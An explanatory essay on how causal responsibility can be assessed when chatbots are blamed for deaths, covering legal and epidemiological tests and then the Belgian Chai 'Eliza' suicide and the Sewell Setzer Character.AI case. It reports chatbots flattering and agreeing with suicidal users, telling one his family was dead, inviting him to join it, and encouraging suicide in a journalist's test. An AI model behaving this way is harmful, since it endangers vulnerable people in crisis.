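# How much of the harm did the chatbot cause? Causal responsibility in publicized cases

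## What it means to say that a chatbot caused a harm

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and the role-playing service Character.AI, run on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to produce a likely reply to the user. Since 2023, relatives, reporters and lawyers have publicly blamed chatbots for suicides, killings, poisonings, frauds and bad decisions, and some of these cases are now in court. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes three suits filed against OpenAI between August and December 2025. In two, parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to a son's suicide. The third alleges that it encouraged a man to kill his mother and himself. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation.

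When people blame a chatbot for a death, they usually mean more than that it caused the death. A typical headline combines four questions: whether the death would have happened without the chatbot, how much difference the chatbot made, whether the company behind it did anything wrong, and who should pay.

The answers can differ. A doctor whose prescription kills a patient through a side effect has caused the death, but Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* points out that he may deserve no blame if he neither knew nor should have known about the side effect. People can also be at fault without causing the harm. A California jury once found that a family had been careless with a child in its charge, but that the carelessness had not caused the child's death. Compensation follows separate rules. Greenland and Robins's *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of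 Attributable Fractions* (1988) reports that when smokers who had also worked with asbestos developed lung cancer, they usually recovered full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos, although smoking had contributed too.

Like headline writers, participants in one study merged these questions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave volunteers a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system chooses to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, fifty participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 on average and the user's at 42. In another version, the user orders the hacking. Participants rated the user's causal role at 82 and the AI's at 62, with a wider gap in blame, 87 against 47. Yet when they judged how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the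 AI, their answers did not differ significantly. Their causal ratings followed choice and control more than any estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The story was about bank fraud and left no doubt about who did what, so the numbers do not apply to a suicide, but jurors may well have the same intuitions.

### What the law counts as a cause

Courts usually begin with the counterfactual question of whether the harm would have happened without the conduct. If it would not have, the conduct is a but-for cause. Nearly every event has many but-for causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give the example of a light switch. The light also needs a bulb, sound wiring and current, but people call flipping the switch the cause because it happens last and the light comes on at once. A chatbot's final messages before a death are conspicuous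 for the same reason, but their timing is weak evidence that they mattered more than an illness or a loss months earlier.

The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) imagines a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the forest is dry, either one is enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if one of them had been absent, so the test gives the absurd result that neither caused the fire. If the forest is wet, the fire needs both, and the test correctly identifies both as causes. Halpern observes that much legal argument about cause is about which causal model fits the facts. In a chatbot case, the dispute is often whether the user's distress was already enough by itself to cause the harm.

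California handles cases like the dry forest with its substantial-factor test, which asks jurors whether the conduct contributed to the harm more than trivially. The leading decision is the Supreme Court of California's *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Damechie Mitchell, a twelve-year-old who could not swim, drowned in a lake in 1985 while in the care of a friend's family. The friend had pushed him into deep water on a paddleboard and, by the friend's testimony, rocked the board before it tipped. This was the case in which the jury found carelessness but not causation. The trial judge had told jurors to look for a "proximate cause", and the Supreme Court concluded that the phrase had probably misled them. In one experiment, 23% of subjects misunderstood it, some taking it to mean an approximate cause. The court also feared that the phrase led jurors to focus on whatever was closest to the harm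 in time or space. It disapproved the instruction and upheld the reversal of the verdict.

*CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's current jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional last sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when there are "concurrent independent causes", meaning causes that would each have produced the harm alone, as in the dry forest example.

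In California, a small contribution to a harm can still count as "substantial." Defense lawyers have argued that some conduct contributes too little to count even if the harm would not have happened without it. The Supreme Court of California rejected that use of the test, and a later decision quoted by the Judicial Council of California treats even a very minor force as substantial if it does cause harm. Under the test, plaintiffs must usually still show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. The exception covers causes that would each have been enough alone, such as lightning and a match in a dry forest. A user's distress and a chatbot's words seldom fit that description, because the words would rarely be enough by themselves to kill someone who was otherwise well. But the exception also covers cases in which different combinations of causes would each have been enough.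 It might apply to a user in crisis who received the same encouragement from a chatbot and from an online forum.

Where the exception does not apply, a company can defend itself as General Motors did in *Soule*, with evidence that the crash would have broken the driver's ankles whatever the car's design. The state's high court held that the jury should have received a specific instruction on that theory. A chatbot company can similarly argue that a user's crisis was too severe for a better product to have changed the outcome. The plaintiff does not have to rule that out but must show that causation is more likely than not, so evidence that leaves the chances even is not enough.

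Other states differ. Garmisa (2021) reports that the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts returned to the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. The court agreed with the reasoning in the 2010 edition of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which had dropped the substantial-factor test. A suit that succeeds in one state could face a differently worded test in another, though the two tests give the same answer in most cases.

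A defendant whose conduct was a factual cause of a harm is not always liable for it. Every harm has causes stretching back indefinitely, so the law limits the consequences for which a wrongdoer must pay. This limit, called scope of liability or, in older cases, proximate cause, rests largely on policy. A harm can fall outside it because of a superseding cause, a later act or event that the law treats as relieving the earlier wrongdoer of liability. According to a California appeal court in *Maupin v. Widling*, a third person's later negligence cuts off liability if that negligence, or the kind of harm it brings, is unforeseeable or extraordinary. American courts have traditionally treated many suicides as superseding causes. A company can therefore win on scope of liability even if its chatbot was a factual cause of the harm.

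### From a group's risk to one person's death

No one can observe what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Lawyers face the same problem in cases about drugs and chemicals, where they often turn to statistics. They separate general causation, whether an exposure can produce this kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it did so in the plaintiff. Open Casebook's *Restatement (Third) of Torts on General v. Specific Causation* treats the connection between a substance and a disease as the special difficulty in such cases. Epidemiologists, who study how often illness and death occur in populations, have a formula for using data about a group to draw conclusions about an individual.

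The formula starts from the relative risk, RR, which is the risk among people with the exposure divided by the risk among comparable people without it. An invented example shows how it works. Suppose that in one year 10 of every 100,000 people die by suicide without using a certain chatbot. That is the base rate, the frequency of the harm in a comparable population whatever the chatbot does. Among users the figure is 15, so RR is 15/10, or 1.5. If the chatbot explains the whole difference, it accounts for 5 of the 15 deaths. Pick one of the 15 at random, and the chance that it would not have happened without the chatbot is 5/15, or one third. This is the probability of causation. In general,

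probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

At a relative risk (RR) of 1.2 the result is one sixth, at 3 it is two thirds, and at 20 it is 95%. It passes one half when RR exceeds 2, a value that has become important in law because civil courts ask whether causation is more likely than not. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* quotes *Cook v. United States*, a 1982 case about swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The federal court held that a relative risk above 2 met the plaintiff's burden of proof.

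The arithmetic depends on conditions that chatbot data may not meet. One is the absence of confounding, which occurs when something else drives both chatbot use and the harm. Lonely or depressed people, for example, may talk to chatbots more and die by suicide more often. If the users in the example would have had 15 deaths even without the chatbot, it caused none of them.

The formula also assumes that the exposure protects no one, which is doubtful for a product that may talk some users out of suicide. Suppose the chatbot prevents 4 of the 10 deaths that would have happened without it and causes 9 new ones. The total is still 15 and RR is still 1.5, so the formula gives one third, but the chatbot caused 9 of the 15 deaths, or 60%.

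Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, allows an inference from a group to an individual only where nothing else marks that person as more or less likely to have been harmed by the exposure. Chatbot cases nearly always include such individual evidence, because the chat log, the stored record of what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, often survives. A log full of encouragement to die should lead to a higher estimate of the chance that the chatbot caused the harm than a log full of recipes.

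Greenland and Robins object that, even with perfect data, the formula counts only the cases that would not have occurred at all within the study period. It misses those that would have occurred within the period anyway, but later. In their example, a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over twenty years, 24 of them develop leukemia, where 18 would have without the radiation. The excess is 6 of 24, or 25%. If the radiation caused leukemia in six men and did not affect the others, 25% is the correct probability of causation. But the radiation may instead have brought on every case five years early. Six men who would have fallen ill just after the twenty years then fall ill within them, which accounts for the excess, and the other 18 fall ill sooner than they would have. In that scenario the radiation contributed to all 24 cases, and the probability of causation is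 100%. The counts are the same in both scenarios, so a larger study would not help distinguish them.

Likewise, among the 15 invented deaths, the chatbot could have hastened some of the ten that would have occurred anyway, by weeks or months within the same year. It would then have caused those too. If it protects no one, the probability that it caused a particular death therefore lies anywhere between one third and one. Broadbent treats the formula as a lower bound. An RR above 2 can support a finding of causation, but an RR below 2 does not by itself show that causation is unlikely. A defender who argued from an RR of 1.5 that the chatbot probably did not cause a particular death would be overclaiming, which means making a causal statement stronger than its evidence, and so would an accuser who assumed hastening without evidence.

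If every hastened death counts as a caused death, the probability of causation can be high even when very little life was lost. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before an artillery shell bursts in his trench. The probability that the bullet caused his death is one, whether it shortened his life by ten seconds or seventy years. Where timing matters, they suggest measuring the loss directly, for example as years of life lost.

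### Why causal shares need not add up to 100%

When a harm has several causes, the percentages attributed to each can overlap, as Rothman and Greenland show with invented cancer rates. In their example, the yearly number of head and neck cancer cases per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people in the last group had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The shares add up to 142% because the cases that required both habits count toward both shares.

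When a harm always needs both causes, the overlap is complete and each cause accounts for 100% of the cases. For example, certain fowl develop yellow shanks only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them and concludes that heredity is the cause. A neighbor who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some of the birds white corn, attributes the color to diet.

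Suppose that a man acts on a delusion, and that both his illness and a chatbot that confirmed his belief were necessary for him to do so. Each then accounts for the whole of the harm. The chatbot's maker would be wrong to attribute 80% of the harm to the illness and conclude that at most 20% was due to its product. Critics of a high estimate for occupational cancer made the same mistake in the 1970s, when they added up the percentages due to smoking, diet and alcohol and argued that little was left for the workplace. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the illness was unnecessary because the chatbot was necessary.

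Shares of compensation have to add up to the total, even when the effects of separate causes do not. Apportionment, the division of responsibility for one harm among several causes or parties, therefore needs a convention. One candidate, which appears in *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims*, is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each factor with its average effect over every order in which the factors could arrive. For the deluded man, whichever factor arrives first does nothing and whichever arrives second brings about the harm, so illness and chatbot each receive one half. That may be a reasonable way to divide compensation, as a jury does when it assigns percentages of fault, but none of the harm would have occurred without the chatbot, even though its share is only half.

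### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern propose a different number, which measures how close an event came to being decisive. If N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). An event that was not a cause has degree zero. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner was decisive and has degree 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has degree 1/6. The but-for test would not count any single vote in the unanimous election as a cause.

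In a hypothetical case, a woman asks a chatbot, a web forum and a friend whether she can safely take two medicines together. All three wrongly tell her yes, and she falls ill.

| How she decides | Is the chatbot's answer a but-for cause? | N | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes them if any source says yes | No | 2 | 1/3 |
| She takes them if at least two say yes | No | 1 | 1/2 |
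| She takes them only if all three say yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |

The chatbot gives the same wrong answer in every row. Only the way she decides changes, and that may not appear in a chat log. The forum and the friend have the same degree as the chatbot in each row, so the degrees total 1, then 1½, then 3. Like causal shares, degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total.

The measure also applies when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test. Chockler and Halpern still count her throw as a cause, with degree of responsibility 1/2, and don't count his as a cause. The same pattern occurs when a user sends one question to a chatbot and a search engine and acts on the chatbot's answer because it arrives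 first. The chatbot is still a cause, but its degree of responsibility is lower because the answer was available elsewhere.

Blame is calculated separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what he knew. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which, the man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. For legal purposes, Chockler and Halpern suggest considering what a person should have known. In a chatbot case, that would include what the company should have known before release about how its product answers people in crisis. A moral judgment also needs to consider intentions and the available alternatives, which neither number reflects.

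### What the chatbot did, and compared with what

All of these methods require specifying what the chatbot contributed and what would have replaced that contribution. Chatbots can contribute to harm in at least five ways, and a comparison that suits one can be useless for another.

| What the chatbot does | Suitable comparison | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|---|
| Gives dangerous or wrong information | A search engine, or a chatbot that refuses or answers correctly | The user would not have found and used the same information anyway |
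| Encourages an act | A safer chatbot that discourages it | The user was still open to a different reply |
| Reinforces a false belief | A safer chatbot that questions the belief | The belief would have weakened, or the user would not have acted on it |
| Displaces other help | No chatbot | The user would have turned to someone else, who would have helped |
| Fails to alert anyone | A safer chatbot whose operator raises an alarm | Someone would have received the warning in time and acted on it |

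When the complaint is that a chatbot provided information, the natural comparison is a search engine. This comparison often favors the defense, because much of what a chatbot can tell a user is already on the web. It fits poorly when the complaint is that the chatbot encouraged the user, because a page of search results doesn't reply to him by name or build on what he confided the week before. Showing that he could have found the same facts through a search doesn't answer that complaint. The comparison also fits poorly when a chatbot reinforced false beliefs, because part of the complaint is usually sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user and flatter him.

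To assess a claim that a chatbot displaced other help, the suitable comparison is with what would have happened without the chatbot. A teenager who confides in a program might otherwise have told a parent, or might have told no one. That comparison is useless for a claim that the chatbot failed to alert someone, because without the chatbot there would have been no conversation to report, so the failure could never make a difference. A sensible comparison for that claim keeps the conversation and adds a warning. The warning would have prevented the harm only if it reached someone in time and that person then acted effectively, and either may have been unlikely. If the chance that it would have reached someone in time was 70%, and the chance that this person would then have prevented the harm was also 70%, the combined chance is 49%, just short of what a civil court requires.

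In a lawsuit, the law partly limits which comparison a plaintiff can use. The Judicial Council of California explains that "conduct" in its instruction means the culpable act or omission behind the claim, such as negligence or a product defect. It does not mean a blameless event that contributed to the harm, such as an alarm clock failing to ring and so putting the plaintiff at the scene of an accident. A plaintiff who alleges a defective design therefore has to compare the chatbot with one that lacks the defect, and it is not enough to show that the user would be alive if chatbots did not exist.

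People can still disagree about how safe the safer chatbot should be. It could have different safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful output, such as refusals, crisis-line messages or review by staff. If the user ignored crisis-line messages from the real chatbot, comparing it with one that shows an extra message will suggest that nothing would have changed. Comparing it with one that ends the conversation may suggest otherwise, unless the user would have reworded the request or opened a rival product. Two experts can read the same log and reach opposite conclusions because they imagined different safer chatbots.

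Population figures also depend on a comparison. A study that compares chatbot users with non-users estimates, at best, the net effect of having the chatbot rather than no chatbot, which includes any lives it saves. A negligence claim depends on the difference between the chatbot as it was and the chatbot as it should have been. A product could save more users than it harms, with a relative risk below 1, and still have caused a death that a better design would have prevented.

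## The Belgian "Eliza" death and how the press spread it

One of the first deaths that the press attributed to a modern chatbot became public on 28 March 2023, when the Belgian newspaper La Libre published an interview with the man's widow. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) calls the couple Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children. Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties, died by suicide after six weeks of talking to Eliza, a character on an app called Chai.

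By Claire's account, his troubles began about two years before the interview. He set aside his doctorate after disappointing results and started reading everything he could find about climate change. He withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could prevent a catastrophe. About a year before his death, well before he discovered Eliza, Claire persuaded him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment. He also occasionally saw another psychiatrist.

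Claire noticed that Pierre was typing more and more, but she learned what he and Eliza had discussed only after his death, when the family found the conversations on his computer and phone. La Libre had access to these conversations and printed a few fragments. Its article mentions no inquest, police inquiry or lawsuit, and no court is known to have ruled on what caused the death.

La Libre reported that Eliza almost always went along with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him, an extreme case of sycophancy. When he worried about what would become of his wife and children, the chatbot replied that they were dead. It told him that he loved it more than he loved Claire, and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. At some point Pierre proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would take care of the planet and save humanity. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked why he had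 not died sooner if he wanted to, and whether he still wanted to join it. He said he did.

Most retellings leave out one detail of the same exchange. When asked whether he had been suicidal before, Pierre mentioned one occasion, after what he took to be a sign from Eliza. If he remembered correctly, he had already been in danger earlier in the six weeks. La Libre does not report whether anyone knew about it.

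### What his widow could and could not know

"Without these conversations with the chatbot, my husband would still be here" is a counterfactual claim. If true, it makes the conversations a but-for cause of the death, but other causes, such as his despair about the climate, may also have contributed.

Claire also spoke a few weeks after the death, so her claim requires only that Pierre would have lived a few weeks longer. That is easier to believe than that he would have recovered or would be alive today.

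Claire had good grounds for part of her belief, since she had lived with Pierre through two years of anxiety and watched him change in six weeks. The log also supports her belief, because it contains an invitation to join Eliza after death, which he could not have got from reading about the climate. La Libre reports that the psychiatrist Pierre saw occasionally shared her view, but it does not give his reasons or say whether he had read the log.

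She could not observe how the same six weeks would have gone without Eliza. Pierre may have talked to the chatbot so much because he was already getting worse, in which case the heavy use was partly a symptom. Without Eliza, he might have taken his idea of sacrifice to another chatbot or a religious forum. The emergency visit shows that he was in trouble before he started using Eliza, but also that a psychiatrist who examined him then did not think he needed to stay.

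Judging the company requires a different comparison, with a safer chatbot. Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI expert, put La Libre in touch with Claire and sat in on the interview. In *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023), she argued that the chat should have stopped, or warned Pierre, as soon as suicide came up. A warning at that stage might have done little for a man who expected Eliza to save humanity. A chatbot that had questioned his beliefs from the first week would have had a better chance of helping him.

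De Ketelaere also told Lovens that someone was amusing himself with Pierre through the chatbot, and pointed to exclamation marks and humanlike phrases in its answers. When Lovens asked what she based this on, she conceded that the platform's rules barred developers from typing replies live, though they could feed it extracts from human conversations. Language models produce exclamation marks and humanlike phrases on their own, so these are poor evidence of a human manipulator.

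In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, writes that VRT and the magazine Knack knew of the case weeks before La Libre published it. Before a planned interview with Claire, his team asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had had psychological problems before he began using Eliza, whether he might have been psychotic, and whether he took medication that affects the mind. The team was told that such questions were intrusive and sensational, and VRT gave up its investigation.

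Verheyden concluded that the published excerpt shows, if anything, that the chatbot did not stop Pierre. That understates the chatbot's role, because it also asked a suicidal man whether he still wanted to join it. The published fragments make it likely that Eliza contributed to his death. Outsiders cannot tell whether he would have lived without it, because that depends on unanswered questions about his medical history, which the family had no obligation to disclose.

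### How the wording changed

As the story spread, other outlets changed details that matter to the question of cause. Some of the confusion began with La Libre, whose introduction said Eliza used ChatGPT technology. It actually ran on GPT-J, an open-source language model from the research group EleutherAI. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* initially attributed the technology to OpenAI. The newspaper corrected the text the next day, but the article's web address still contains "ChatGPT".

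The mistake pointed readers to the wrong company. Even EleutherAI had little to do with how Eliza behaved. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan acknowledged to Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that blaming EleutherAI's model would be inaccurate, because Chai itself had done all the work of making the chatbot "more emotional, fun and engaging".

The press also changed who had thought of the sacrifice. La Libre attributed the idea to Pierre. Euronews' *AI chatbot blamed for 'encouraging' young father to take his own life* (2023) did too, but added that Eliza then encouraged him. Inquirer's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* reported instead that the chatbot suggested he sacrifice himself. The difference matters to the counterfactual because Pierre might have reached the idea without Eliza if it was his own, but that is much less likely if the chatbot suggested it.

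The press also used stronger verbs as the story spread. In *Widow Says Man Died by Suicide After Talking to AI Chatbot*, Landymore wrote on the website Futurism that Eliza had "repeatedly urged" Pierre to kill himself. The fragments of the log published in La Libre contain no repeated urging, though the unpublished part may. The Indian site ThePrint attributed to Claire the claim that a chatbot can "compel" a man to die by suicide, but she was quoted as saying only that Pierre would still be alive without the conversations. Four days after the interview appeared, the headline of *Techno-Hell* (2023), on the partisan American site PJ Media, read "AI Uses Climate Change Terror to Goad Man Into Suicide, Succeeds". This implied that the chatbot had intended to kill Pierre, which goes beyond Claire's but-for claim.

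Retellings also changed his medical history. La Libre described severe anxiety about the climate and gave no diagnosis. AlterNet's *Widow says AI chatbot encouraged husband to commit suicide* said he had "severe depression". Euronews left out the emergency visit, the clearest public sign of an earlier crisis, and reported Claire as saying that his state before Eliza was worrying but not so extreme that he would kill himself. Someone who read only that version would think her claim that he would not have killed himself without Eliza was better supported than it is.

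Public databases of reported harm involving AI repeated some of these errors. AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* applies "reportedly" to the suicide, which nobody disputes, but states the chatbot's encouragement as fact. Its *Belgian Man* page is dated 27 March 2023, although Claire withheld the date of death and by then had been a widow for some weeks. The AI-written entry in OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) correctly names GPT-J but later calls Eliza a "ChatGPT-based chatbot".

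### From news story to research data

Researchers later used the press accounts as evidence. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 cases in which they say chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to severe psychological harm. They classified Pierre's case as psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and described a progression from anxiety to psychotic ideas of self-sacrifice. They wrote that his widow and "psychiatrists" held the chatbot partly accountable, but La Libre reported that view from only one psychiatrist. Nobody has published a diagnosis of psychosis.

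The label shaped the rest of their study. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 summarize each case as a harmful action and its outcome, then write 120 new scenarios from each summary by varying the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. The resulting 2,160 scenarios produced 157,054 turns of simulated conversation with four language models. This is a reasonable way to find out how models answer people in distress, whether or not Eliza caused Pierre's death. It cannot confirm that Eliza did, because that claim was part of the study's input.

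The philosopher Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, sorts the attitudes behind statements that a chatbot is conscious into ten kinds, from strategic pretence to bizarre delusion. He offers Pierre as a possible example of bizarre delusion, relying on Euronews for the facts. He argues that Pierre must have believed, at least implicitly, that Eliza could understand an offer and keep a promise.

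That is plausible for a man who, in his last exchange, asked a chatbot for a hug. But Peters also writes that he "sacrificed himself for Eliza's promise to save the planet". La Libre printed a proposal for such a bargain, but no promise from Eliza. By the definition Peters uses, a delusion survives clear evidence against it. The chatbot never contradicted Pierre in the log, so we can't tell from it how he would have responded if it had.

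### Which cases become news

Pierre's story reached the public through a series of chance events. His family found the conversations saved on his devices, and his father-in-law saw De Ketelaere on television and wrote to her. She brought in a journalist, and the log contained lines striking enough for a headline. A death after months of dull or deleted messages would be unlikely to reach the public, even if the chatbot had contributed more to it. News reports therefore favor cases with vivid logs, which also make a chatbot look most like the cause.

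Research samples drawn from the news have the same bias. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose their six categories of harm partly because documented cases were available. Two men each appear twice among their 18 entries, a Florida man under addiction and homicide and a British man under homicide and psychosis. Another entry describes testers who posed as vulnerable teenagers.

People's own posts are a wider source. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, gathered 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and one about chatbot addiction. Even in these forums, "Mental-Health Harms and Harmful Outputs" accounts for only 56 posts, or 4.7%, in their table of themes, compared with 14.9% for addiction, dependency and the displacement of relationships. The researchers warn that public posts may overrepresent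 extreme experiences. People with no complaints also had little reason to join these forums.

People whom a chatbot helped are even harder to find, because when a suicide is prevented, there is no death to report and no grieving family to call a newspaper. Peters cites studies in which companion chatbots eased loneliness and reduced suicidal thoughts. 404 Media notes that one study of the companion app Replika relied on a questionnaire, and that Replika was not offering therapy as a key service at the time. A user who believes that a chatbot saved his life is making the same kind of claim as Claire, and it is hard to verify for the same reason.

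### When coverage itself does harm

Reports of suicide can lead to further suicides. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, and rose more when the story received more publicity. He named this the Werther effect, after the hero of a Goethe novel whose death young readers were said to have copied. Later research has found the clearest increases after celebrity suicides, particularly in suicides by the same method when reports described it. The evidence is weaker for suicides by people the public had never heard of, such as Pierre. There is also some evidence that stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis reduce suicides.

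These studies mostly compare death rates before and after publicity, so they rarely identify which individuals the coverage affected. Imitation also complicates any future study of chatbot users. If heavy coverage of chatbot suicides leads some vulnerable readers who use chatbots to attempt suicide, part of the harm that appears to come from the chatbots will have come from the reporting.

In response to this evidence, the World Health Organization advises journalists against sensational headlines, descriptions of the method, and explanations that reduce a suicide to a single cause. Suicide usually has several causes, so a single-cause explanation is likely to be inaccurate. It may also lead a reader in a similar position to see death as the natural result of his situation. Many guidelines also discourage publishing suicide notes. La Libre printed Pierre's last exchange with the chatbot word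 for word, and a final conversation of this kind is close to a suicide note.

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* objects to searching for a culprit at all, a habit it traces from cyberbullying to social media to Amazon and now to generative AI. This pattern is a good reason to be suspicious of headlines that name a single cause, but it does not show whether the chatbot contributed to this man's death. And if the complexity of suicide excused the chatbot, it would excuse every other contributor too.

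### What the publicity achieved

Claire told La Libre that she spoke out so that others would not go through what her husband had. Another Belgian newspaper, De Standaard, followed up on the story in *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide* (2023). It created its own character on Chai and pretended to be depressed. The chatbot tried a few times to cheer the reporter up, then encouraged suicide. No alarm or referral to a crisis service appeared.

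This test is stronger evidence about the product than anything in the coverage of Pierre's death, because it showed that Chai lacked a basic safeguard without requiring a guess about what Pierre would otherwise have done. De Standaard sent a screenshot to the company, and a few days later Rianlan sent one back in which the app displayed a warning when a user mentioned suicide. His co-founder William Beauchamp told Motherboard that Chai would now show a helpful text under unsafe topics, as Twitter and Instagram did. But when Vice tested Eliza again, according to Euronews, the chatbot first tried to dissuade the user and then supplied the harmful information.

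Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, met the family and called the death "a serious precedent". The Brussels Times reported that he also set up a working group on the European Union's draft AI Act. In August 2023 a group that included De Ketelaere complained to two Belgian authorities about Chai's age checks, transparency and handling of personal data. The complaints did not require proof that the app had caused Pierre's death.

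The app's improvement either did not last or did not go far enough. In March 2026, three years after the interview, Australia's online safety regulator reported that Chai had not directed users to support services after detecting self-harm in their messages.

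## The death of Sewell Setzer and whether a suicide breaks the legal chain

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, eleven months after Pierre's story appeared. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) describes the suit as one of the first in the United States to accuse an AI company of failing to protect children from psychological harm.

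Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from Garcia's complaints. The company denied her allegations, and the lawsuit ended before trial.

### Ten months on Character.AI

Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children of twelve and over. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) summarizes Garcia's allegations about what followed. He talked mostly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called Dany. Some of the conversations were sexual. Within a couple of months he had become addicted, was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school basketball team.

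His parents sought help from a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. According to the complaint, the therapist did not know about Character.AI. Garcia told the ABA Journal that she discovered her son's relationship with the chatbot only after his death (*Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*).

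On 23 February 2024 Sewell got into trouble at school, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about Dany and would do anything to be with her again. Garcia alleges that he tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. While searching for the phone, he found his stepfather's pistol, which police determined had been hidden and stored in compliance with Florida law.

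He found the phone on 28 February. In his last messages he promised to come home to Dany, and the chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. When he asked what it would say if he could come home right now, it replied, "please do my sweet king". Garcia alleges that he acted within seconds.

### What the messages can show

Neither side of that exchange mentions death. A language model continuing a love story can produce "come home" as an ordinary line about a reunion, while a boy who has decided to die can read it as an invitation. Factual cause depends on how the boy read the line. The company's fault depends on whether it should have expected a child to read it that way.

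In an earlier conversation, the chatbot asked Sewell whether he had been considering suicide, and he answered that he did not know whether what he had in mind would work. The complaint quotes the chatbot's reply as "That's not a reason not to go through with it." KTVZ, an Oregon television station, quotes a longer version from the screenshots, which opens with "Don't talk that way." This version first discourages him, then seems to dismiss his reason for hesitating. It was a dangerous answer to give a child, but the longer version looks more like a confused reply than steady encouragement.

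In another conversation, Sewell told Dany that he felt meaningless in a cruel world but would keep living and trying to get back to her. The attachment was then one of his stated reasons for staying alive. His journal also lists his experiences with Daenerys among the things he was grateful for. These passages are good evidence that the chatbot mattered a great deal to him, but weaker evidence that its effect was harmful throughout. They are also consistent with the danger becoming acute when he lost access to it.

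Another weakness of the log is that Character.AI let users edit a chatbot's replies. Garcia acknowledged in her complaint that the word "edited" appears under some of the messages she recovered, and she could not tell whether the original replies were better or worse. The company should have had the originals, and they would probably have come out at trial.

### Would he have lived?

Garcia told the BBC that her son would "without a doubt" be alive if he had never used Character.AI, The Western Journal reported. By her account, his decline began after he downloaded the app. This order fits her claim, but depression often first appears in the early teens, so the timing is weak evidence by itself. Sewell's journal is stronger evidence, because in it he connected his distress to Dany in his own words.

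Garcia also alleges that she would have kept him off the app if the company had warned her about it. Her conduct supports this, since she and his stepfather found him a therapist and confiscated his phone. But she alleges too that Sewell repeatedly got around restrictions, once by borrowing her computer for schoolwork and opening a new email account so he could sign up again. A warning in April 2023, before he was attached to Dany, would have had a better chance of working than one the following winter.

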